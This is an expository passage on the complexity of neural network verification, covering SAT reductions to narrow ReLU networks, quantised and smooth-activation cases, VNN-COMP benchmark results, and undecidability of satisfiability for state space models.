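If the first base-4 digit is 1 or 3, F removes it. Otherwise F gives 1, and the value stays there because F(1) = 1. The code 29/64 goes to 13/16, then to 1/4, then to 0. The number 3/8, whose base-4 digits are 1 and 2, goes to 1/2, then to 1. Applying this one small gadget n times gives 0 for the 2ⁿ codes of length n and for no other number. Each further application replaces every zero with two new ones nearby, for example 5/16 with 21/64 and 23/64, so the sets of zeros are successive stages of a fractal.

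F jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/4 and at 3/4, so no ReLU network can compute it. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep line over a short interval of length ε, and a network with two units per layer can compute the resulting function. But the steep line takes every value between 1 and 0, which creates false zeros. For example, when n = 2, the input 1/4 − ε/4 maps to 1/4 and then to 0, although it is not one of the codes of length 2, which are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Every false zero lies within ε of a code that is too short, in this case 1/4.

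A filter gadget fills in the missing digits of short codes with 1s, so 1/4 becomes 5/16, the code for true, true. The encoding reserves the digit 0 to mark missing digits. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the completed assignment also violates some clause, and the network should reject it.

The remaining difficulty is that a false zero is only close to a short code, and later layers magnify the difference. Every shift multiplies it by up to 4, and the clause stage shifts once for each variable in each clause. For n variables and m clauses, Bournez and colleagues bound the stretching by a factor of 2n in the filter, 4^(2mn) in the clause stage, and 4^(m²+1) in a last gadget that counts the 3s in p. They therefore choose

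ε = 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2)

which keeps the total effect on the count below 1/16. The network outputs the number of violated clauses plus the value of the fractal gadget, which a fourth unit has carried through all the clause layers. If the formula is satisfiable, the output is 0 at the code of a satisfying assignment. If it is unsatisfiable, the output is at least 1/2 for every input, because either the fractal gadget contributes 1/2 or the count is at least 15/16.

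A reduction can use a tiny ε because the number of digits needed to write it grows only polynomially, but such values are far from anything in engineering practice. For two clauses over three variables, ε is 2⁻⁵², about the relative precision of 64-bit floating-point numbers. For 100 clauses over 50 variables, it is 2⁻⁴⁰⁴⁰⁴. Soltanalian's proof that hardness survives random noise covers wide networks with one hidden layer, and it gives no reason to expect this construction's hardness to survive it.

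### Which widths are hard

| Width | Only valid codes as inputs | All inputs in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | NP-complete | open |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

At width 1, each layer applies a monotone function of the form relu(ah + b) to a single number h. Compositions of monotone functions are also monotone, so a network with L hidden layers computes a monotone function with at most 2L + 2 linear pieces. A program can list the pieces and check whether any of them reaches the target value. Bournez and colleagues conjecture that checking is already NP-hard at width 2. At width 3, the network has no spare unit to carry the value of the fractal gadget, and using that value as the starting value of p makes the network wrong for some inputs.

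*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that deciding whether a network's output can be positive is NP-hard even for a single input, if depth is unlimited. The paper also gives an algorithm that lists all linear regions of a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of width w in time proportional to w^(kd), apart from a polynomial factor. This is polynomial if both d and k are fixed, but if only d is fixed, k remains in the exponent. For the networks of Bournez and colleagues, w = 4 and d = 1, so the bound is 4ᵏ. The NP-hardness proof also unpacks the input digit by digit, but it uses a larger base and many units per layer, so it doesn't settle the case of constant width.

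Some questions about deep networks with one input are easy. To check whether the output takes every real value, one can set all biases to zero and evaluate the network at 1 and −1. The answer is yes exactly when the two results have opposite signs.

The width-3 network with the counting gadget outputs the exact number of violated clauses for each code, so its zeros among the codes correspond one to one to the satisfying assignments. Bournez and colleagues use this to show that counting these zeros is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula (#P-complete). They also show that deciding whether more than half of the codes are zeros is complete for PP, the class of such majority questions. Neither result has yet been extended to all inputs in [0, 1], because the filter can send several inputs to the same assignment.

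Approximating the smallest output is also hard, and this result carries over to networks of width 4. By Håstad's theorem on 3-SAT, it is NP-hard to tell a network whose minimum is 0 from one whose minimum is almost m/8, where m is the number of clauses. With 800 clauses, the two minimums are 0 and just under 100. If each clause has three different variables, a random assignment violates an eighth of the clauses on average. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish a formula that has a perfect solution from one whose best assignment is only slightly better than random guessing.

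Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, remove the limit on depth by applying one width-4 network repeatedly to its own output, as in a control loop. For every Turing machine, they construct such a network that simulates it step by step. One of the network's four values becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never decreases afterwards, so invalid encodings don't count as solutions. Deciding whether some input reaches a target region within T applications is NP-complete if T is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if it is written in binary. Without a limit on the number of applications, the problem is undecidable.

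These simulations also depend on exact arithmetic, because each step of the machine multiplies errors by 4. The three researchers expect the NEXPTIME-complete and undecidable cases to disappear for networks that can't increase the distance between two points, a restriction that some architectures enforce.

### Rounded numbers

Real hardware uses number formats with a fixed number of bits. A network with one 16-bit input has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a program can try them all, however deep the network is. Keeping both the width and the number of bits constant therefore makes the problem easy, at least in theory, but limiting only the number of bits does not.

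Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, distinguish three classes of feedforward networks:

- Rational networks have fractions as weights and compute exactly. The results in the previous section concern these.
- Quantised networks have weights that are already in a fixed-width format, and they round after each operation.
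- Dynamically quantised networks have exact fractions as weights, and the instance separately names the format in which they are to run. This happens when someone imports a trained network and chooses a precision for it.

The conditions on inputs and outputs also come in two kinds. Linear specifications are lists of linear equations and inequalities. Bit-vector specifications combine the bits of numbers with "and", "or" and "not" and compare the results. They can require, for example, that the last bit of an output is 1. A list of linear inequalities can't express this, because only every second number in the format meets the condition.

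| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | NP-complete | not studied |
| Quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantised, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

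The upper bound is simpler for quantised networks than in the rational case, because the input has no more bits than the format allows and so can itself serve as the certificate.

The lower bound reuses the reduction from 3-SAT. Its gadgets need only the constants 0, 1/2 and 1 and sums no larger than the number of clauses, so 16 bits for the integer part are enough for tens of thousands of clauses. The gadget meant to exclude fractions doesn't work as printed, because it also outputs 0 at x = 1/2. The theorem still holds, because relu(−bool(x)), which uses the bool gadget of Sälzer and Lange, can replace it. This function is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere between them.

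The jump to PSPACE comes from a lower bound that Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić published in 2021. The jump requires both bit-vector specifications and dynamic quantisation, in which an instance gives the number of bits in binary, so a short instance can demand numbers with exponentially many bits. Some readers took the bound as a sign that quantisation makes verification harder, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the richer specifications. Their own results show that bit-vector specifications are not enough on their own, because the problem remains NP-complete for networks that are already quantised.

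Polynomial memory is still enough for fixed-point numbers of that length. An automaton can read inputs and outputs one bit at a time, starting from the least significant bit, and store only its position, the carries, the information needed for rounding and a guess about which units are active. Floating-point addition must first align two numbers with different exponents, which may require the automaton to remember exponentially many bits. A constant exponent width limits how far the numbers must be shifted. The exact complexity for general floating-point formats is open.

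The NP upper bound for dynamically quantised networks with linear specifications is less secure than the table suggests. Alsmann and colleagues assume that converting the weights to the chosen format takes polynomial time. If the format has exponentially many binary places, just writing down the rounded value of 1/3 takes exponential time, so their proof doesn't cover this case as it stands. The row for quantised networks is the relevant one for a network that runs on real hardware, with 8 to 64 bits per number.

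### Smooth activations

For activation functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), it is unclear whether exact checking is possible even in principle. Reachability for sigmoid networks is a question about real numbers, addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers, addition and multiplication, and asked whether one exists when the exponential is included. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still lists a positive answer as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by a new route, under the same assumption. Allowing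 a tolerance makes the question decidable, but still hard. Suppose the verifier must answer yes if some output comes within δ of the target region and no if every output stays more than 2δ away, and may answer either way otherwise. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that this version is NP-complete at width 6 for the sigmoid and the other common smooth activations.

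## Verification tools on trained and on constructed networks

In the 2017 paper that contains the NP-completeness proof, Katz and colleagues also tested their verification program, Reluplex, on 45 trained networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units across six hidden layers. Its five inputs describe the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

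### The aircraft networks in 2017 and 2026

Reluplex avoids checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLUs, then repairs the units whose values violate v = relu(s). If it repairs the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. It also computes bounds on each unit's weighted sum s. If the bounds show that s can't be negative, the unit is active and needs no split. After Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units, these bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

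Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these five:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 | 1,522,384 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds for all | 7.8 hours | 52,080 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 hours | 58,914 |
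| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11.1 hours | 116,697 |

Checking the first property took about 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The violation in the last row was a real defect, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

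Some methods struggled with these networks, though. On eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, two general-purpose logic solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three quickly but ran out of time whenever it had to split a problem into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

Verification time also depended heavily on the size of the permitted input region. Katz and colleagues checked whether one network's advisory stays the same for all inputs within a distance δ of a given point. The proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01, 1,331 seconds for δ = 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1. A larger region leaves more units undecided, so the same network can be easy or hard to verify depending on the property being checked.

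The aircraft networks are now a standard test in the annual neural network verification competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 186 pairs of a network and a property, with a time limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, including the property on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. All three used graphics processors, so the improvement reflects better hardware as well as better algorithms.

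### Formulas as test cases

Nobody knows the right answer in advance for most questions about trained networks, so a verifier's mistakes can go unnoticed. A network built from a logical formula avoids this problem if the builder knows whether the formula is satisfiable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) uses the reduction from SAT to make 96 such tests. They cover eight numbers of variables, from 5 to 144, and six ratios of clauses to variables, from 1 to 6, with one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula for each combination.

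Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output is 1 minus the clause penalty Σⱼ relu(1 − sⱼ) that Sälzer and Lange also use, so it equals 1 only if the penalty is 0. The second output adds up a gadget for each variable:

x − relu(2x − 1)

This gadget rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It is never negative on the permitted range, so the gadgets' outputs can't cancel each other, and their sum is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. Manino and colleagues introduced it because they had also noticed that the original gadget of Katz and colleagues allows fractional inputs. The networks have between 15 and 1,152 hidden units.

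They then translated the networks into C programs and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them, with 900 seconds of processor time per question. Such tools can account for the rounding of floating-point numbers, which most dedicated network verifiers ignore. The same study covers several other families of networks:

| Family | Source of the weights | Hidden layers | Questions | Correct answers, average over eight tools |
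|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded (output can't change faster than input) | training | 2, with 4–24 units | 108 | 9.8% |
| SAT ReLU | formulas | 1, with 15–1,152 units | 96 | 7.6% |
| Polynomial approximation | training | 1–4, with 4–1,024 units | 96 | 6.6% |
| Hopfield (error-correcting) | a fixed rule | 1, with 4–64 units, applied repeatedly | 80 | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | training | 2, with 64–256 units | 296 | 3% |
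| Probability density | training | 2–3, with 32–64 units | 35 | 0% |

The SAT ReLU networks are second from the top. They should be at the bottom if construction from a formula made networks unusually hard in practice. Size explains more of the differences. ESBMC, the most successful tool that gave no wrong answers, solved all 12 formulas with five variables, four of those with eight, and none of the larger ones. On the Lipschitz-bounded networks, 10 of its 16 successes were on the narrowest ones. CBMC solved 41 of the SAT ReLU tests, more than ESBMC, but got another 24 wrong.

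The unsatisfiable formulas are also poor examples of worst-case hardness. Manino and colleagues start from the contradiction X₁ ∧ ¬X₁ and repeatedly replace some clause C with the two clauses C ∨ Xₖ and C ∨ ¬Xₖ. The first step might give

(X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ ¬X₁

Merging such pairs in reverse order leads back to the contradiction, so every formula made this way has a proof of unsatisfiability with fewer steps than the formula has clauses. Unless NP equals coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof of any kind, and this procedure can't produce them. The failures on these tests are mostly evidence about the software verifiers.

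Dedicated network verifiers do much better on networks of this type. The 2026 competition included 100 such networks, built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100. Two others, NNV and n2v, found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove that any of the other 50 were unsatisfiable, since such a proof has to cover every input.

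Perfect scores on this set do not conflict with NP-hardness, because the formulas are small. Modern SAT solvers solve random formulas with 100 variables in well under a second. The developers also knew to expect this type of test, since *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) already lists it among those that tools entered.

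### Results on larger trained networks

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of the questions concern two small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units each, and it solved 91% of the rest. The tool computes linear bounds on all units at once and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months.

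| Benchmark | Source of the weights | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT ReLU | formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100% |
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | training | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | training | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet16, images | training | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, images | training | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
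| CIFAR-100, images | training | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

VGGNet16, by far the largest network in the table, has a perfect score, partly because some of the questions about it let only a single pixel vary. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows how much of the input may change.

The people who propose benchmarks select the questions, so the percentages don't estimate how often verification succeeds on trained networks in general. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that a basic method could already verify. For a set of vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack had found a misclassified variant, which left almost no counterexamples that could expose a wrong proof. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, and α,β-CROWN for 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main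 track, so α,β-CROWN's 61.5% is the safer figure.

One set of results in the report by Ladner and colleagues has no such filtering. It covers six image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to determine whether small changes to the pixels could alter the classification, and it ran out of time in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%.

This is the best evidence here that hard questions are uncommon for trained networks, but it concerns networks that their developers trained to be easy to verify. The share of questions left open also varies a lot between networks. Two of the six classify CIFAR-10 images and were tested with the same size of pixel change, 2/255 of the full range. The narrower one classifies 83.5% of unaltered images correctly, and 6.6% of the questions about it remained open. The wider one classifies 85.4% correctly, and 14.3% remained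 open. The competition used 60 questions about the six classifiers, deliberately including many of the slow ones, and the best tool solved 38.

### How many activation patterns occur

A verifier only needs to consider the activation patterns, or combinations of active and inactive units, that some permitted input produces. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, in a network with random initial weights, the average number of patterns is at most roughly the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. Depth doesn't appear in this bound. In the paper's experiments, the counts stayed at about this level during training, even when the task was to memorise data.

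For one of the aircraft networks, the rule of thumb gives 300⁵, or about 2.4 × 10¹² patterns, instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰. That is still too many to examine one by one, but bounds can rule out many patterns at once, which is why Reluplex needed only tens of thousands of splits.

The number of patterns clearly separates trained networks from the width-4 networks of Bournez and colleagues. By the rule of thumb, a network with one input should have a number of patterns roughly proportional to its number of units. The fractal gadget produces at least 2ⁿ patterns for a formula with n variables, because each of its 2ⁿ separate zeros needs its own pattern. A trained network with one input is very unlikely to have so many patterns for its size.

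The number of activation patterns doesn't separate trained networks from constructed ones with one input per variable. In a SAT ReLU network with n variables, the 2ⁿ inputs made of zeros and ones all have different patterns, because relu(2x − 1) is active at x = 1 and inactive at x = 0. The rule of thumb for an ordinary network with n inputs also has n in the exponent and allows far more than 2ⁿ patterns. An ordinary network with 100 inputs may therefore have as many patterns as one built from a formula with 100 variables. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, so a small number of patterns can't be why verification often succeeds on them. A better explanation is that the input regions are small, so many units keep the same state throughout each region.

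### Networks that someone else supplies

If a network is too hard to verify, a developer who controls training can train another, or use a training method that makes verification easier and accept some loss of accuracy. The worst case therefore hardly matters to this developer, as long as the properties to be verified concern small regions or few inputs.

An inspector who receives a network from someone else has no such choice. A complete verifier, meaning one that always reaches a correct answer if given enough time, has to handle whatever arrives, including a network that its supplier has made hard to check. This needn't change the network's behaviour at all. Suppose the weighted sum s of some unit always lies between 1 and 5, so that the unit is always active. Then

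relu(s) = 3 + relu(s − 3) − relu(3 − s)

The right-hand side computes the same value, but with two units that both change state at s = 3, so the verifier may have to split on them. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, likewise rewrites trained networks to turn units with a fixed state into units without one. In the 2026 competition, two tools solved all 120 questions in the Relusplitter set, which includes both original and rewritten networks. PyRAT, which had solved every aircraft question, solved 78%. Difficulty therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on which function it computes, though the best tools could still verify the rewritten networks at this scale.

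Verification tools had more trouble with hidden counterexamples. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains questions with deliberately planted inputs that violate the property being checked but that standard search methods tend to miss. Of its 60 questions, α,β-CROWN solved 59 and got one wrong, and Vibecheck solved 53. No other tool solved more than 27, and NeuralSAT, which solved 27, also gave eight wrong answers. α,β-CROWN's developers had proposed the benchmark, which may have helped their tool.

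The theoretical evidence for the inspector's side is Soltanalian's smoothed analysis, in which worst-case hardness survives random noise in the weights. An average-case theorem about trained networks would need a probability distribution over the networks that training produces, which depends on the data, the architecture and the training method. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem uses a distribution over untrained networks, but it bounds the number of activation patterns, not the time verification takes.

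The failures on larger trained networks are also inconclusive. A timeout can mean that a question is inherently hard or only that the tool's bounds are too loose, and questions about the aircraft networks that timed out in one decade were solved routinely in the next. α,β-CROWN still leaves more than a third of the selected questions unanswered even for the competition's small transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters.

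## Counter machines and temporal logic inside a state space model

Unlike the feedforward networks discussed so far, which have a fixed number of inputs, a state space model reads words of any length. A search for a word it accepts therefore has infinitely many candidates and may never stop. Alsmann and Lange proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a word exists if the model computes with exact numbers. They also analyzed how hard the problem is when the word length or the number of bits is limited.

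### One layer and two types of gate

A layer of a state space model turns a sequence of vectors x₁, x₂, … into a sequence z₁, z₂, … of the same length:

hₜ = gate(xₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + inc(xₜ)

zₜ = φ(hₜ, xₜ)

The vector hₜ is the state, gate(xₜ) is a matrix, inc(xₜ) is a vector and φ is a feedforward network. The first line, called the recurrence, is the only part that carries information from one position to the next. φ works on one position at a time, and its output goes to the next layer and never back into the state.

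A time-invariant gate, as in the S4 architecture, is a matrix that can mix the coordinates of the state but stays the same at every step. A diagonal gate, as in the S6 layers of the Mamba models, can change with the current token but only scales each coordinate separately. A constant diagonal matrix fits both definitions, so a hardness proof that uses only such matrices covers both classes.

### Adding up columns

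The reduction from zero-one integer programming, whose checker appears in the opening section, needs only the identity matrix as its gate. Suppose the columns are (1, 3) and (2, 1) and the target is (3, 4). Each token adds its column to the first two coordinates of the state and adds 1 to its own tally in the last two. At the end of the word, the output network applies

N∧ ∘ (N₌₃ ∥ N₌₄ ∥ N≤₁ ∥ N≤₁)

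| Word | Final state (sum; tallies) | Sum tests | Tally tests | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | (3, 4; 1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 | (2, 6; 2, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1; 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The model accepts only the words "1 2" and "2 1", which matches the instance's one solution of selecting both columns.

If m is the largest entry of the d columns, no valid word can produce a number above d·m, so about log₂ d + log₂ m bits are enough. Alsmann and Lange use this bound to extend the NP-hardness to fixed-width arithmetic, provided the instance also includes the number of bits. The argument doesn't cover a constant width such as 8 bits, because the numbers in large instances need more bits.

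### Checking the run of a counter machine

A Minsky machine is a minimal computer with a finite list of states and two counters that hold natural numbers. In each state, it either adds 1 to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero, subtracting 1 if it isn't. Marvin Minsky proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches its final state.

Alsmann and Lange translate each machine into a state space model that accepts exactly the words that describe a complete run. Each token names an action and the state that the action leads to. Consider a machine that starts in q₀, adds 1 to its first counter and moves to q₁. In q₁ it subtracts 1 and stays there if the counter is positive, and moves to the final state q₂ if the counter is zero. The correct run is the word

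(add, q₁) (subtract, q₁) (zero test, q₂)

The model has three layers:

- The first adds up the effects of the actions, +1, −1 or 0, so its state holds both counters at every position.
- The second recalls the machine's previous state, and its feedforward network outputs a positive number if the current step is illegal.
- The third sums these outputs. The model accepts if the sum is 0 and the last token names the final state.

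A run is legal only if each step fits the one before it, and φ can't look back. The second layer therefore stores the history of each machine state in the digits of one number. If xₜ is 1 when the machine is in q₁ at step t and 0 otherwise, the recurrence

hₜ = ¼·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

puts the current bit before the point and the earlier bits after it, as base-4 digits. Subtracting the current bit leaves a number y. If the previous bit was 0, y is at most 1/12, however long the history is, and if it was 1, y lies between 1/4 and 1/3. One gadget that reads the previous bit is

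relu(8y − 1) − relu(8y − 2)

which is 0 up to y = 1/8 and 1 from y = 1/4 onwards. With a factor of ½ instead of ¼, there would be no gap, which is also why the width-4 networks of Bournez and colleagues use base-4 digits. Alsmann and Lange took this device from Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*.

| Token | First counter | Stored number for q₁ | Previous state | Violations |
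|---|---|---|---|---|
| (add, q₁) | 1 | 1 | q₀ | 0 |
| (subtract, q₁) | 0 | 5/4 | q₁ | 0 |
| (zero test, q₂) | 0 | 5/16 | q₁ | 0 |

The second layer starts with q₀ already in its state, so the first step has a predecessor too.

The step check tests both the transition and the counters. To check that the transition is legal, a network can add up relu(previous + action + next − 2) over all legal transitions, where previous, action and next are each one bit, and subtract the total from 1. The result is 0 for a legal step and 1 for any other. The counter must not be negative after a subtraction, and it must be 0 at a zero test. Alsmann and Lange express each of these conditions as "if x then y" with the gadget 1 − min(1, 1 − x + y), which is 1 only if x = 1 and y = 0. Without the subtraction in the example, the counter is 1 at the zero test. The third layer's sum then becomes positive and stays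 so, and the model rejects the word even though it ends in q₂.

The machine halts if and only if the model accepts some word, so model satisfiability is undecidable. The theorem holds for both time-invariant and diagonal models because all three gates are constant diagonal matrices.

The result also holds at log-precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the word length. A run of n steps can't raise a counter above n, so a million steps need only about 20 bits per counter. But the question concerns words of every length, and no fixed number of bits is enough for all of them.

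### Temporal logic with six bits

For constant width, Alsmann and Lange start from linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe words. "Next p" holds at a position if p holds at the following one. "p until q" holds if q holds now or at some later position and p holds at every position from now until just before that one. Deciding whether some finite word satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete.

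The logic looks forwards and the recurrence carries information from left to right, so the model reads the word in reverse. Each subformula gets its own coordinate, which is 1 at the positions where the subformula holds and 0 elsewhere, and the layers evaluate small subformulas before the larger ones that contain them:

- "Not p" is 1 − p.
- "p and q" is relu(p + q − 1).
- "Next p" is the previous bit of p in the reversed word, which the digit device recovers.
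- "p until q" uses the recurrence hₜ = pₜ·hₜ₋₁ + qₜ, followed by min(1, hₜ).

A formula with k subformulas, j of them of the form "next p", needs k + j layers. For the formula "a until b", the token b sets the state bit to 1, a preserves it, and c erases it by making the gate 0. The word "a a b c" satisfies the formula, and its reversal "c b a a" gives the states 0, 1, 1, 1. The word "a c b" doesn't satisfy it, and its reversal "b c a" gives 1, 0, 0.

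Six bits are enough for every formula. The digit device only has to distinguish numbers up to 1/8 from numbers between 1/4 and 1/2, and the wider intervals leave room for rounding. In the layer for "until", if p and q both hold at many positions in a row, the state counts 1, 2, 3 and so on, because the cap of 1 applies to the layer's output, not its state. This is harmless if the arithmetic saturates, meaning that a result too large for the format becomes the largest representable number. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*. If numbers wrap around instead, using "p and not q" as the gate keeps the state at 0 or 1.

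### Can a fixed gate erase?

The reduction uses an input-dependent gate only for "until". With a fixed gate A and exact arithmetic, the state after n tokens is

hₙ = Aⁿh₀ + Aⁿ⁻¹·inc(x₁) + … + A·inc(xₙ₋₁) + inc(xₙ)

Changing one early token from b to c therefore changes the final state by the same amount, whatever comes after it. No later token can erase the difference, which c must do in the example. A nonlinear recurrent network can erase it by computing relu(h + p − 1) inside the loop, which equals p·h when h and p are bits. A state space model has its ReLUs outside the loop, so in exact arithmetic only the gate can multiply the old state by 0.

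This doesn't prove that a whole model with fixed gates must fail, because φ and further layers might make up for it. Alsmann, Noori and Lange conjecture that no time-invariant model with a fixed number of bits can recognise the words over a, b and c whose last letter other than a is b. They say a proof is difficult because the coordinates of the state can interact and saturating arithmetic behaves irregularly.

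Saturation actually appears to refute the conjecture. Let v be 2 for b, −2 for c and 0 for a, and let every sum stop at 3 and −3. Two coordinates with a fixed gate can compute

uₜ = v(xₜ)

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁) + v(xₜ)

A letter b raises s by 2 immediately and by 2 again at the next step, so even from −3 it brings s up to at least 1. A letter c likewise brings s down to at most −1, and the letter a adds nothing. Starting one step after a b or c, the sign of s shows which of the two came last. At the b or c itself, φ can read the letter directly. As long as the hardware adds the numbers in the order written, the cap erases the effect of earlier letters, which the gate can't do. Replacing the layer for "until" with this one extends the PSPACE-hardness to time-invariant models with saturating arithmetic and a constant number of bits.

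### Upper bounds and remaining gaps

If the length limit is written in unary, the guess-and-check argument from the opening section puts the problem in NP. If the limit is written in binary, the guessed word may be exponentially long, so the same argument puts the problem in NEXPTIME.

For fixed-width arithmetic with no limit on word length, Alsmann and Lange bound the length of the shortest accepted word by counting states. A model with L layers, d coordinates and b bits per number has at most 2^(Ldb) combined states. In a long enough accepted word, some combined state occurs twice, and cutting out the tokens in between leaves a shorter accepted word. Repeating this gives an accepted word of length at most 2^(2Ldb).

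An algorithm can guess such a word one token at a time, storing only the current state and a counter for the length. For 10 layers, 20 coordinates and 6 bits, the state takes 1,200 bits, although the word may have up to 2²⁴⁰⁰ tokens. By Savitch's theorem, removing the guessing increases memory use at most polynomially, so the problem is in PSPACE. If the instance gives b in binary, a single number may have exponentially many bits, and the bound rises to EXPSPACE.

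The table lists the results of Alsmann and Lange:

| Setting | Time-invariant gates | Diagonal gates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | undecidable | undecidable |
| Log-precision | undecidable | undecidable |
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits | in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from 6 bits |
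| Number of bits in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

The PSPACE-hardness for a length limit written in binary also comes from temporal logic. A satisfiable formula of size s has a satisfying word of length at most s·2ˢ, and the instance can include that limit as a number of about s binary digits.

Alsmann and Lange leave open the gap between PSPACE and EXPSPACE in the last row. They doubt that an EXPSPACE lower bound is easy to prove, because the instance abbreviates only the number of bits and contains the rest of the model in full.

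Alsmann and Lange's counter-machine reduction seems to offer a way, though. Three counters that can hold numbers up to about 2^S are enough to simulate an algorithm with S bits of memory. A model with b-bit numbers can check the runs of such a machine if it also rejects every run in which a counter reaches the largest representable number. In saturating arithmetic, (c + 1) − c is 0 at that point instead of 1, so one more gadget can detect it. If b is written in binary, S can be exponential in the size of the instance, which would make the problem EXPSPACE-complete. The argument would also cover time-invariant models, because the gates are constant diagonal matrices. If b is written in unary, it would make the problem for those models PSPACE-complete. Alsmann and Lange don't draw these conclusions.

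### What the model computes and what the word supplies

The reduction shows less about the capacity of state space models than Alsmann and Lange's abstract suggests when it describes the undecidability as "reflecting the computational power of SSM". The input word contains the whole run of the Minsky machine, so the model never computes a next step. Its recurrence only adds, shifts digits and keeps or clears bits, while the feedforward networks do all the comparisons and look up the transitions. The undecidability comes from the search over runs of unlimited length.

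The reduction does give a lower bound on capacity, since it shows that state space models at log-precision can recognise the correct runs of any given counter machine. The temporal logic construction gives another. Alsmann, Noori and Lange restate it with past-time operators, so the model no longer has to read the word in reverse. They conclude that diagonal models with a fixed number of bits can recognise every star-free language, which recovers an earlier theorem of Sarrof and colleagues. At log-precision the models can also compare counts, so they can recognise words made of n a's, then n b's, then n c's.

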